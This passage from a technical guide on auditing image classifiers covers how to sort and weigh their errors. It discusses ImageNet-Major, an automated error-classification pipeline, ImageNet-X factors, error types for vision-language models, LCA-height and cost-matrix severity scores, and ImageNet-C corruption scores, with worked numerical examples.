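Discussion probably improves the verdicts, but it makes the final votes useless for measuring agreement, because the reviewers have influenced one another. An auditor who wants to know how reliable the sorting is should record each reviewer's answer before the discussion starts. Hiding the model's confidence would also be safer, since a high number could make a reviewer more willing to accept a doubtful answer.

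### Major errors and ImageNet-Major

The panel rated severity separately from type. It counted dough labelled "jigsaw puzzle" as a major error, but a kuvasz labelled "Great Pyrenees" as a minor one, since both are large white dogs. (Other methods give severity a number instead of two levels.)

Of ViT-3B's 378 errors, 40.7% were major. The panel also reviewed Greedy Soups, a more accurate model made by averaging the weights of several trained networks. Greedy Soups made 249 errors, of which 35.7% were major. The difference between the two percentages could be due to chance, but Greedy Soups made far fewer major errors, about 89 compared with about 154.

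An audit requirement should limit major errors per picture, not their share of all errors, because a model can lower that share by making more minor errors. If a model makes 10 major and 10 minor errors on 1,000 pictures, half of its errors are major. If it makes 30 more minor errors, only a fifth are major, even though the model is worse.

A model can also beat a human expert on overall accuracy and still make major errors, including some that most people would never make. On 1,000 images that human experts also labelled, ViT-3B scored 97.8% and the best expert 97.4%. The expert did better than the model on objects (99.0% to 98.1%) but much worse on animals and other organisms.

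Vasudevan and colleagues collected some of the worst errors into a small test set, ImageNet-Major (ImageNet-M). They took the images on which ViT-3B had made major errors, ran three other strong models on them, and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made a major error. ViT-3B gets none of these right because they were all chosen from its errors. Greedy Soups gets 19 right, and a version of CoCa gets 42, the best result in the study.

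Most older classifiers, some from as early as 2012, get between 10 and 25 of the images right, more than some of the much stronger models used to choose them. The score is therefore a poor measure of a model's general accuracy. An auditor can still use the set as a list of known failures to check, if somebody reviews any new answers. Severity depends on the answer as well as the image, so a new model could make a minor error on an image where earlier models made major ones.

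### An automated pipeline

A panel can't review the errors of hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced it with a program that puts each mismatch through a series of tests and stops at the first one that explains it:

1. **Class overlap.** The program accepts a prediction that means the same as the label or is more general, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
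2. **Missing labels.** It accepts any answer that is right under multi-label scoring. This test explains up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.
3. **Fine-grained error.** The researchers sorted ImageNet's classes by hand into 161 groups, called superclasses, that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. A French horn labelled "cornet" stays within one group. The groups contain 2 to 31 classes, and 74 classes belong to no group.
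4. **Out-of-vocabulary object.** The program looks for signs that the picture shows something similar to the prediction but not on the list.
5. **Non-prototypical example.** It checks whether Vasudevan's panel had put this image in that category.
6. **Spurious correlation.** It checks whether the predicted class and a correct class often appear together in other pictures. A picture of a ski mask and a mountain labelled "ski" passes this test. The list has 1,019 such pairs, taken from the ReaL labels, and leaves out pairs from the same superclass and pairs that occurred only once.
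7. **Model failure.** Anything still unexplained goes here. In slides with the same title, Müller, Fischer and colleagues give the example of a basket or hamper labelled "pillow".

The first two tests remove apparent errors, and the others sort what is left.

The fourth test, for out-of-vocabulary errors, is the most complicated. The program first uses CLIP to find the ten training images most similar to the picture, and checks whether any of them has a label from the same superclass as the prediction. If so, it collects related names from WordNet, some on ImageNet's list and some not, and has CLIP choose the one that best matches the picture. The error counts as out-of-vocabulary only if that name isn't on the list.

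For example, a model labelled a picture "bicycle-built-for-two" when the reference label was "suit". Four of the ten similar images came from the right superclass, and CLIP's best match was "safety bicycle", which isn't an ImageNet class. The program therefore attributed the error to the lack of a class for ordinary bicycles, with "bicycle-built-for-two" as the nearest available label. The model labelled another picture, of an airship above a street with carriages, "jinrikisha" (a rickshaw). The carriages probably prompted this label, but none of the similar images showed an open cart, so the test rejected this explanation. The test can miss an object that takes up only a small part of the scene.

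### Findings on 962 models

Peychev and colleagues ran the program on 962 models and found that more accurate models have a smaller share of unexplained errors. For manufactured objects, this share falls about three times as fast once multi-label accuracy passes roughly 93%. For the best models, the tests explain up to 85% of the errors that remain under multi-label scoring.

The mix of errors depends on what the pictures show. Fine-grained confusion accounted for up to 88% of a model's errors on organisms but up to 50% on manufactured objects. Spurious correlations were more common for objects, where they caused up to 15% of the best models' errors. Models trained on more images had a lower share of unexplained errors than others with the same accuracy, while architecture made little difference.

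Some of the improvement may come from the annotations. Reviewers had updated the labels by checking predictions from ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, so the labels probably fit the answers of similar models best. The images marked as non-prototypical also come only from those two models' errors. All these labels predate the complete relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, which could turn some of the unexplained errors into correct answers.

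The tests explain a much smaller share of errors on harder pictures, at most about half for the best models on ImageNet-A. Peychev and colleagues had to skip the non-prototypical test on that dataset because nobody had annotated the images for it.

### How well the program matches the panel

Peychev and colleagues compared the program's types with the panel's for all 378 of ViT-3B's errors:

| Panel's type | Errors | Program agrees | Program finds no explanation |
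|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 (79%) | 25 |
| Fine-grained with an out-of-vocabulary object | 54 | 20 (37%) | 14 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 (13%) | 23 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 (40%) | 0 |

The reported agreement with the panel is 73.1% on 316 errors, excluding the 62 that had no explanation. This figure is high partly because most errors are fine-grained. A program that called every error fine-grained would match the panel on 68.7% of the same 316, and kappa is only 0.44. For Greedy Soups, the reported agreement is 74.1%, and calling every error fine-grained would give 73.2%.

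Peychev and colleagues looked at the 85 errors where their program and the panel disagreed, and found the panel's answer clearly better in only 32. This is some evidence that the panel was also inconsistent, but the researchers were judging their own program. The judgment of an outside reviewer who didn't know which answer came from the program would have been more convincing.

The program is useful for spotting broad trends in fine-grained errors across many models. It's much less reliable for finding spurious correlations, where it agreed with the panel on only 7 of 52 cases. An auditor shouldn't depend on it to find out whether snow in the background causes errors.

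"Model failure" is also not a dependable label for severe errors, although Peychev and colleagues treat it as one. The panel had called 39 of the 62 unexplained errors fine-grained, with or without an out-of-vocabulary object. Many of them may be confusions that the superclasses didn't cover, so a person should look at each one before reporting it as severe.

### The mildest explanation

When an error has several possible explanations, the program assigns the mildest. This rule gives the same result every time and keeps the program from labelling an error as severe when there is a reasonable excuse for it. It is a sensible choice if the auditor only wants to know how many errors have no obvious excuse.

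This sorting is a bad choice for an audit of unusual poses because it can hide the weakness the auditor is looking for. An overturned school bus labelled "snowplow" could count as a non-prototypical example, because it is an unusual view of a bus that looks a bit like something else. If the two vehicles share a superclass, the error would count as fine-grained, which Peychev and colleagues consider minor.

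Suppose an auditor shows a model 500 pictures of overturned vehicles and allows unexplained errors on at most 2% of them. The model makes 40 confirmed errors. Of these, 12 are confusions between similar vehicles, 20 occur because the odd pose makes the vehicle look like something else, and 8 have no explanation. If the auditor counts the 20 pose errors as non-prototypical, 8 errors are unexplained, or 1.6% of the pictures, and the model passes. If not, 28 are unexplained, or 5.6%, and it fails.

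The model would probably fail under the published program, but only because the non-prototypical test can't work on new pictures. The test depends on a list of 36 ImageNet images that the panel had already marked. Each of the 20 errors would therefore be unexplained unless another test caught it.

Peychev and colleagues suggest extending the list to a new dataset by reviewing unexplained errors that several good models share. In a pose audit, this could excuse the most important errors. If every good model fails on overturned buses, they share a serious weakness, and marking the pictures as non-prototypical would remove those errors from the count.

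Some studies of multimodal models use other rules. *ROSE* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to click on the right places in a picture, first checks whether the output is valid, then whether the clicks are in the allowed region, then their number, and finally their exact location. This order isn't based on how mild the errors are. Each failure counts once, so the shares add up to 100%, but a badly formatted answer can hide an error in what the model saw. *BEAR-Bench* (2026) instead allows several labels per failure. Its annotators sorted 62 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro this way, using categories such as misreading a chart or miscounting.

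In a pose audit, it is better to allow several labels per error. The auditor can then label a misclassified bus as both "resembles another vehicle" and "unusual pose" without deciding which explanation is milder. The shares of errors under each label may add up to more than 100%, which the report should mention.

### What was unusual about the picture

"Fine-grained" is a type of error because it describes how the prediction relates to what is in the picture. Pose, background and lighting are properties of the picture and stay the same whatever the model predicts, so "unusual pose" is not a type of error. If a model labels one overturned bus "minibus" and another "punching bag", it makes two different types of error, even though both buses are in an unusual pose.

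*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) records how each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images differs from typical images of its class. An annotator compared each image with three typical pictures of the same class, which were those the classifier ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the highest confidence. The annotator then ticked any of 16 factors that made the image different, including pose, background, colour, lighting, texture, size in the frame and whether something blocked the object. Only one person annotated most images, but several people checked a subset.

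They measure a model's weakness on a factor f with an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio}(f) = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with } f}{1 - \text{accuracy on all images}} = \frac{P(f \mid \text{error})}{P(f)}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model errs twice as often on images with the factor as overall. For a Vision Transformer with 84% top-1 accuracy, the ratios for texture, blocked objects and subcategory (an unusual breed or variety) were between 2.02 and 2.11. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in most of the 2,200 models they studied. Pose was one of the factors that models handled well.

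Readers can infer very little about overturned buses from this result. The annotators ticked "pose" for 39,862 of the 50,000 images, because the factor includes any difference in pose or position, such as an animal facing left instead of right. When a factor applies to 80% of the images, its error ratio can't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, even if every error falls on those images.

To reduce this problem, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept one main factor per image, chosen by comparing each ticked factor with the annotator's written description. Pose was then the main factor for 15,031 images, so its ratio can be at most 3.3. But most of these images probably still show ordinary changes of view. Some other factors became very rare, and a blocking object was the main factor for only 80 images.

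An audit's result can depend on how broadly annotators define an unusual pose. In an invented test of 1,000 pictures, the model makes 100 errors, 50 of them on the 200 pictures with very unusual poses. Its error rate on those pictures is 25%, which is 2.5 times its overall rate of 10%. If the annotators also tick "pose" for 600 pictures with small differences, on which the model makes 40 errors, its error rate on all 800 is 11.25% and the ratio drops to 1.1. If the audit allowed no ratio above 1.5, the model would fail under the narrow definition and pass under the broad one.

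A high ratio doesn't prove that the factor caused the errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that the original labels were least accurate on much the same factors where the best models did badly. Part of the models' apparent weakness on texture and subcategory may therefore come from wrong labels. An auditor should calculate these ratios from confirmed errors only.

For some properties, it's easier to mark the object directly than to compare it with typical pictures. Volkov and colleagues' annotators mark objects that are toys or drawings, that appear only in a reflection, or that people can identify only by reading text. An auditor could add a similar mark for "more than 45 degrees from its usual upright position", which requires much less judgement than "different pose".

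Fixing one weakness can create another. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with random colour changes, it became less sensitive to unusual colours and brightness but more sensitive to pose. An auditor retesting a model after a fix should therefore recalculate the ratios for all the factors.

### Types for multimodal models

Multimodal models can name the right object and still describe it wrongly. A model might describe an overturned school bus as "a school bus driving along a snowy road". If the evaluator maps this description to a class name, it counts as correct, but it would be badly wrong for a rescue service. Error types for free-text answers therefore need to cover more than the object's name.

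*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) sorts errors into three main types. Object blindness means the model fails to identify a clearly visible object. Semantic drift means it identifies the object but gets something about it wrong, such as its colour or what it is doing. Prior bias means it gives an answer that would be plausible for this kind of scene, whatever the picture shows. A fourth type covers errors about space or number, and a fifth covers everything else.

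Erol compared two small models that can run on local devices, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (compressed to 4 bits) and SmolVLM2-500M. GPT-4o sorted 100 failures for each model on each of two tasks, answering questions about pictures and writing captions. These counts follow from the published shares:

| Type | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
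| Semantic drift | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Space or number | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

Erol calculates percentages from the first three types only. On that basis, semantic drift makes up 51.9% of Qwen's failures on questions, but it accounts for only 28 of all 100 failures. The last two types together account for nearly half of the 100.

The study also tested the models on blurred pictures, but none of these types come from that test. Erol blurred 100 pictures that both models had classified correctly, and each model then misclassified three. Three failures per model are too few to show whether blur changes the mix of errors. An auditor would need far more, at several strengths of blur, to find out.

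The error types are uncertain because GPT-4o received only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the images. These don't show whether an object was clearly visible, so GPT-4o can't reliably separate object blindness from prior bias. Erol acknowledges this and suggests repeating the sorting with a judge that receives the images.

Some of the failures may not be errors. The reference caption for one picture describes two women waiting at a bench by a street. SmolVLM2 described a woman sitting on a bench and talking to another woman. A simpler, rule-based classifier in the study labelled this as object blindness, although the model's description mentions both women and the bench.

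### The most proximal cause

When several types fit an error, Erol's rule is to choose the "most proximal cause", meaning the one whose correction alone would make the answer right. For a pose audit, this is better in principle than choosing the mildest explanation, because it doesn't favour explanations that excuse the model.

Under this rule, an error can sometimes fit more than one type. If a model calls the overturned bus a snowplow, better recognition of overturned vehicles would fix the error, which suggests object blindness. The model might also have answered correctly if it had relied less on the snow, which suggests prior bias. Without a picture of the same overturned bus on a dry road, choosing between the two types is mostly guesswork.

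Erol's results may not follow the rule, because the prompt for GPT-4o leaves it out. The prompt contains only a short definition of each category and an instruction to choose exactly one. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which studies how models read text in images, tells its annotators to record a calculation error, not a factual one, when a calculation error leads to a wrong final answer. A specific instruction like this is easier to apply consistently than a general rule about causes.

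The best set of types also depends on the task. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) assigned one of eleven causes to each of 8,573 failures by 24 multimodal models on visual reasoning tasks. The two most common were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). But in the "alien viewpoint" tasks, misidentification caused only 8% of the failures, while errors about which way something was facing caused 28% and errors about lines of sight caused 23%. An audit that only tests whether models can name objects would miss errors like these.

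The same study found that when at least five models failed on a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Comparing several models is therefore a poor way to tell whether an error is excusable.

### Agreement between annotators

Erol doesn't measure whether two judges would sort the same failures the same way. The study reports two values calculated with the kappa formula, 0.017 and −0.038, but they compare different failures from different models. Erol says these values don't measure reliability, and an auditor shouldn't quote them as if they did.

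Other studies have measured how well annotators agree on error types. *Reading, Not Thinking* sorts errors into seven types, and kappa between its human and model annotators was at least 0.57. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the researchers sorted 127 failures of multimodal models into genuine errors, bad or ambiguous annotations, and format mismatches. Their kappa was 0.65, and each pair agreed on 86.6% to 92.1% of the failures.

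*On the Limits of Scale* also compared two automated judges with the majority vote of the three people. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 88.2% of the failures and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.3%. But the majority called 84.3% of the failures genuine errors, so a judge that always answered "genuine error" would have matched Claude's score. High agreement means little when one type is so common, as fine-grained errors were for Peychev's program.

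An auditor should have two people sort the same sample of errors separately and report how often they agree on each type. If they rarely agree on which errors come from spurious correlations, for example, the auditor can still report the total number of errors but can't check whether the model meets a limit on errors of that type.

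## Putting a number on how bad an error is

An auditor may have to choose between a model that makes thirty mild errors and one that makes four serious ones. Sorting the errors by type doesn't settle this, because the types have no common scale. Evaluators usually create one by measuring how far apart two classes are in a hierarchy, or by having somebody assign a severity score to each confusion.

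### Distance in a class hierarchy

This small invented tree contains five ImageNet classes:

- artefact (height 3)
  - motor vehicle (height 2)
    - bus (height 1)
      - school bus
      - minibus
    - truck (height 1)
      - snowplow
      - tow truck
  - punching bag

The height of a node is the number of steps down to the furthest class below it. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific node that contains both, and its height is the severity of confusing them. For a picture of a school bus, the correct answer has severity 0, "minibus" has 1, "snowplow" has 2 and "punching bag" has 3.

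Another score, path length, counts the steps between the two classes in the tree. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports both path length and LCA height. In the tree above, the path from school bus to snowplow takes four steps (up to bus and motor vehicle, down to truck and snowplow). The path from school bus to punching bag also takes four, because that side of the tree has fewer levels. The two errors are therefore equally bad by path length, but the punching bag is worse by LCA height.

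Heights also have an odd scale. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, point out that if every node has two branches, each extra level doubles the number of classes below it. An ancestor of height 2 covers 4 classes and one of height 8 covers 256. Averaging heights treats an error of height 8 as four times as bad as an error of height 2, but that ratio is only a convention.

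### Two averages, each with a flaw

ImageNet's organisers once also scored entries using the class hierarchy, but dropped this score because it ranked entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) revived the idea and found that ImageNet classifiers had become far more accurate over the years, but the severity of their remaining mistakes had hardly changed.

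They used two averages. Suppose a model gets M of N images wrong, and h_i is the LCA height for image i. Then

$$\text{mean severity per mistake} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad \text{mean over all images} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

Error severity can be averaged over all images or over the mistakes alone. Both averages use the same sum, since right answers add nothing to it, so the mean over all images is the error rate multiplied by the mean per mistake.

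One measure can improve while the other gets worse. The table shows three of the classifiers that Bertinetto and colleagues tested on 608 ImageNet classes, arranged in a tree of height 13. The second and third used the tree during training to discourage confusion between distant classes.

| Training method | Error rate | Mean per mistake | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
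| Hierarchical loss, strong setting | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Barz and Denzler's method | 41.53% | 6.69 | 2.78 |

If an audit required a mean severity of at most 6.8 per mistake, the standard classifier would fail and the two less accurate ones would pass. A limit of 2.3 on the mean over all images would reverse these results.

Karthik and colleagues point out that a model can lower the mean per mistake by making extra mild mistakes, the same weakness that the share of major errors has. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes of height 8, so its average is 8. A second model makes the same ten mistakes and ten more of height 2. Its average is only 5, although it is strictly worse and its total has risen from 80 to 100. In general, if a model's m mistakes have a total height of d, and n extra mistakes add a total of e, the average falls whenever the extra ones are milder on average:

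$$\frac{e}{n} < \frac{d}{m}$$

Karthik and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers. At strong settings, the two training methods that Bertinetto and colleagues had proposed produced about as many severe mistakes as standard training, but many more mild ones.

*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) reports an extreme case. On iNaturalist-19, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species, one classifier had the lowest mean height per mistake, at 1.82 compared with 2.39 for standard training. But it misclassified 74.7% of the images, compared with 36.4%, so the total height of its mistakes was greater, at 55,241 compared with 35,458.

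Karthik and colleagues recommend the mean over all images instead. Garg and colleagues object that this average includes a zero for every right answer, so it favours models that make fewer mistakes and hardly reflects how bad the mistakes are. Results from Bertinetto and colleagues support the objection, because this average rose almost linearly with the error rate.

Averaging the height of mistakes over all images can favour a model that makes fewer but more severe mistakes, which matters if the client can tolerate mild mistakes but not severe ones. In an invented test of 1,000 images, one model makes 100 mistakes of height 2 and another makes 20 of height 9. Their means over all images are 0.20 and 0.18, so the second model has the better score even though all its mistakes are severe.

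An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the number of mistakes at each height. In the example with heights 8 and 2, the report would show that all ten severe mistakes remained and that ten mild ones were new. The requirement can then limit severe mistakes directly, for example by allowing at most five mistakes of height 6 or more per 1,000 images.

Garg and colleagues propose a similar check for progress, in which the total height should fall without a rise in the number of mistakes. Their own training method nearly passes on iNaturalist-19, where it lowered the total height by about 5% but made 14,859 mistakes, compared with 14,846 for standard training.

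### Different trees and ranked answers

An average height also depends on the shape of the tree. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, note that the largest possible distance in one collection of aircraft pictures is 3. Garg and colleagues found that most classes in the tree of 608 ImageNet classes have no neighbour at height 1, so for them even the mildest mistake has a height above 1. An average of 2.5, which would be excellent for the ImageNet classes, would therefore be terrible for the aircraft.

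Sani and Anand propose a score between 0 and 1 that compares a classifier's ranking of the classes with the ranking the tree implies. For a school bus, "minibus" should come second, followed by the trucks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, two classifiers each labelled 77.8% of the images correctly, but they scored 0.05 and 0.76 for the order of their top five answers. Their mean severities per mistake were close, at 2.33 and 2.21, so nearly all of the difference was in the answers below the first.

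This score is useful if a product shows several suggestions. It adds nothing if the system acts only on the first answer, because for a single answer the score equals top-1 accuracy. It also requires ranked answers, which a multimodal model that gives only one name doesn't provide.

LCA height has the opposite limitation, since it uses only the model's top answer. An error gets the same severity whether the model chooses "snowplow" with confidence 0.51 or 0.99. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) points out that LCA height is therefore not a proper scoring rule. A model can't improve its average score under a proper scoring rule by misreporting its probabilities.

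### Why distance is a poor measure of harm

Confusing two species can be dangerous even when they are close together in a biological tree. The death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom, for example, belong to the same genus, but mistaking the first for the second can kill somebody. Mistaking a death cap for a tennis ball would be absurd but probably harmless.

Bertinetto and colleagues introduce their work with an example that has the same problem. They argue that a self-driving car makes a much less serious mistake when it takes a lamppost for a tree than when it takes a person for a tree. But WordNet classifies people and trees as organisms and lampposts as artefacts, so its distances rate the dangerous mistake as the milder one.

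Harm also depends on what the system is for, so the same tree can't be right for every task. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman, 2025) gives the example of a house cat that a model labels either "dog" or "jaguar". In a DNA-related task, "dog" may be the worse error, because jaguars are more closely related to house cats. On a trail camera for animal control, "jaguar" is probably worse, since it could send people out to look for a dangerous animal.

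WordNet distance is somewhat better at showing whether two classes are similar. Vasudevan and colleagues compared it with the error types that their panel had assigned to ViT-3B's mistakes, counting a shared parent as distance 1 and a shared grandparent as distance 2. The panel had called 64.0% of all errors fine-grained, meaning that the two classes were similar. The share was 80.9% at distance 1 and 54.3% at distance 3. Classes that are close in WordNet therefore tend to be similar, but classes further apart can be too. For example, the panel judged a confusion between goblets and vases, which are 4 apart, to be fine-grained.

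That comparison concerns error types and doesn't test whether distance predicts major errors. Vasudevan and colleagues have published the panel's severity rating for every mistake, so someone could check this. Until someone does, an auditor shouldn't use a cut-off such as "height 4 or more" in place of human severity ratings.

### Trees with adjustable weights

Lanus and colleagues keep the tree but let the tester decide how much each level matters. Every edge gets a weight, and the weights on each path from the root to a class must add up to 1. Let s be the total weight of the edges that the paths to the true class and to the answer have in common, and u the total weight of the edges that only one of them uses. The score is

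$$\frac{s - u + 2}{3}$$

which is 1 for a right answer and 0 when the two classes share nothing but the root. (This is for true classes at the bottom of the tree. Lanus and colleagues rescale it for more general ones.)

The table applies this to a picture of a school bus, using the invented tree. The weights on the path to "school bus", from top to bottom, are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 in the first version and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the second. The other vehicles have the same weights at each level.

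| Answer | Most weight near the top | Most weight near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Minibus | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Motor vehicle | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Snowplow | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Punching bag | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model loses little for naming the wrong vehicle when most of the weight is near the top. Putting most of the weight near the bottom makes the vague but correct answer "motor vehicle" score higher than the wrong answer "minibus". Weights can therefore give partial credit for vague answers, which multimodal models often produce.

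The weights can also reverse a ranking. Lanus and colleagues compared a cautious model, which gives answers that are too general, with an aggressive one, which gives answers that are too specific. The two models were right equally often. With most weight near the bottom, the cautious model scored 0.89 and the aggressive one 0.74. With most weight near the top, the aggressive model scored higher, at 0.98 to the cautious model's 0.96.

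One variant of the score, which rescales by the predicted class instead of the true one, failed badly. With most weight near the bottom, it gave 0.77 to a model that always chose the most distant label and only 0.62 to the cautious model. All these models were invented tables of answers, so the study doesn't show how often real models would change rank. Still, the failure is a reason to test a scoring rule on a deliberately terrible set of answers before using it in an audit, which takes little effort.

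### Cost matrices

A cost matrix assigns a penalty to each kind of error directly, without using the class tree. It has a row for every answer and a column for every true class, and the entry C(k, j) is the penalty for answering k when the truth is j. To score a model, the auditor averages the penalties for its answers. LCA heights are one way to fill in the matrix, but they always make it symmetric. Penalties set by hand can be asymmetric, so that calling a person a tree counts as much worse than calling a tree a person.

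A system can also use the matrix to choose its answers. If a classifier gives class j the probability p_j, the expected cost of answering k is

$$R(k) = \sum_{j} C(k,j)\, p_j$$

and the system picks the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a classifier gives the overturned bus probabilities of 0.40 for snowplow, 0.35 for school bus and 0.25 for minibus. With LCA heights from the small tree as costs, the expected costs are

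- snowplow: 2 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.20
- school bus: 2 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.05
- minibus: 2 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.35 = 1.15

The system answers "school bus", although "snowplow" was the most probable class.

Karthik and colleagues prove that tree heights can't change which class is chosen when one class has a probability p above 0.5. That class and any other class have a lowest common ancestor at some height h. The classes below that ancestor add at least h × p to the expected severity of choosing the other class, and at most h × (1 − p) to that of choosing the probable one. All remaining classes are equally far from both. Since p is more than half, the probable class always has the lower expected severity.

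Modern classifiers are often this confident, so the rule changes few of their top predictions. When Garg and colleagues applied it to the standard classifier on iNaturalist-19, the mean severity per mistake fell only from 2.39 to 2.33.

The proof doesn't hold for penalties set by hand. For example, the penalty might be 100 for labelling a person as a tree and 1 for the reverse. A model that assigns a 90% probability to "tree" and 10% to "person" should then still choose "person", because the expected penalty is 0.9 for "person" and 10 for "tree".

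Expected costs are reliable only if the model's probabilities are. Karthik and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the 608 ImageNet classes. It was 1.6 percentage points for the standard classifier but 57 points for one trained to use the tree, whose expected costs would be practically meaningless. If a multimodal model returns only a name, without probabilities, an auditor can use the matrix to score its answers but not to choose them.

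The choice of penalty also affects which answers are best. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) treats LCA height, tree distance and other scores as alternative penalties, each with its own best rule for choosing an answer. An auditor who scores with one penalty while the system minimises another will therefore understate what the model can do. This is still the right test if the client's product will keep choosing answers the way the system does now.

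### Who sets the costs

People who know the consequences of each error should set the severity scores. That usually means the client and experts in the field, but also those the errors would harm, since a client may take a risk to pedestrians less seriously than pedestrians do. A complete matrix for ImageNet would need 999,000 scores, so in practice they would have to set scores for groups of classes, such as one score for any person mistaken for an object. Groups based on consequences are better than branches of WordNet, particularly for demeaning labels, whose harm has nothing to do with distance in the tree.

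The ranking of models can depend heavily on the weight given to each kind of error. Suppose an auditor tests two models on 1,000 street pictures. Model A labels 30 lampposts and 2 people as "tree", while model B labels 10 lampposts and 4 people as "tree". If a lamppost error has a weight of 1 and a person error has a weight of c, the totals are 30 + 2c for model A and 10 + 4c for model B. Model A has the lower total only if c is greater than 10.

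| Cost of a person error | Model A | Model B | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 18 | B |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 50 | 130 | 210 | A |

The auditor doesn't need an exact value for c here. The client only has to decide whether mistaking a person for a tree is more than ten times as bad as mistaking a lamppost for one. Reporting this break-even point is more honest than reporting one total, which hides the assumption. This is an old problem in statistics. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) cites a 1999 paper by Adams and Hand on comparing classifiers when the costs are uncertain.

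High penalties also make the result depend on very few pictures. At a penalty of 50, two more person errors would raise model A's total from 130 to 230 and make it the higher of the two. An auditor who uses such penalties needs many more pictures of people. If the client considers an error unacceptable however rarely it occurs, a separate limit on that error is better than a high penalty, because good results elsewhere can always offset a penalty in an average.

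People often find it easier to compare outcomes than to put a number on how bad an error is. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) builds on this by showing someone pairs of confusion matrices, which are tables of how often each true class receives each answer, and asking which they prefer. In the example, a client who prefers model A must put c above 10. The auditor could then offer a choice between 60 lamppost errors with one person error and 10 lamppost errors with three person errors. A client who prefers the second option puts c below 25, so after two questions the auditor knows that c is between 10 and 25.

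One common score in this field assigns a weight to the accuracy on each class. It can count buses more heavily than lampposts, but it treats "snowplow" and "punching bag" as equally bad answers for a bus.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives costs from existing annotations. The cost of an error is higher when annotators agree on the image's label and lower when they disagree. This needs no extra work from experts, but it assumes that agreement reflects importance, which the paper lists as a risk. The paper also advises checking whether low agreement is concentrated in a particular group of people, because the costs would then reproduce a bias.

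In an audit of unusual poses, severity scores based on annotator agreement could understate the errors that matter most. If annotators work quickly and disagree about an overturned bus, a model's failure to recognise it gets a low score, although a rescue service would consider it one of the worst errors. An auditor who wants to use such scores should collect the annotations without a time limit and compare a sample of the scores with the client's own ranking of the same errors.

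## Combining errors across distortions and angles

An auditor who tests a model on photographs with 15 distortions, each at five strengths, gets 75 error rates. A requirement such as "at most 35% errors on degraded pictures" needs a single number, and the auditor can combine the rates in several ways. These methods can rank the same models differently, so the requirement should specify which one to use.

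### The ImageNet-C scores

The best-known method comes from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built from ImageNet's validation images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (including brightness) and four digital effects such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

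Some of these corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, misclassifies 92.3% of the images with impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour) but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. To make the corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E_{s,c} is the model's top-1 error (100% minus its top-1 accuracy) on corruption c at strength s, its corruption error is

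$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c$$

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the easier corruptions more weight. One percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, which can change how models rank. Suppose an auditor uses only these two corruptions. One model misclassifies 30% of the brightness images and 70% of the noise images, and another misclassifies 36% and 62%. The second model has the lower average error (49% against 50%), but the first has the lower mCE (64.5% against 65.4%).

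The name mCE can also stand for different formulas. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any baseline, even a hypothetical model that is always wrong, which turns the mCE into a plain average. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses that version, with 19 corruptions instead of 15, and calls it mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the version with AlexNet as the baseline, and notes that studies have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C.

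For most audits the plain average is better. A client can't do much with knowing that a model makes 77% as many errors as AlexNet, and a limit such as "at most 35% errors" doesn't depend on any other model.

### Subtracting the errors on clean images

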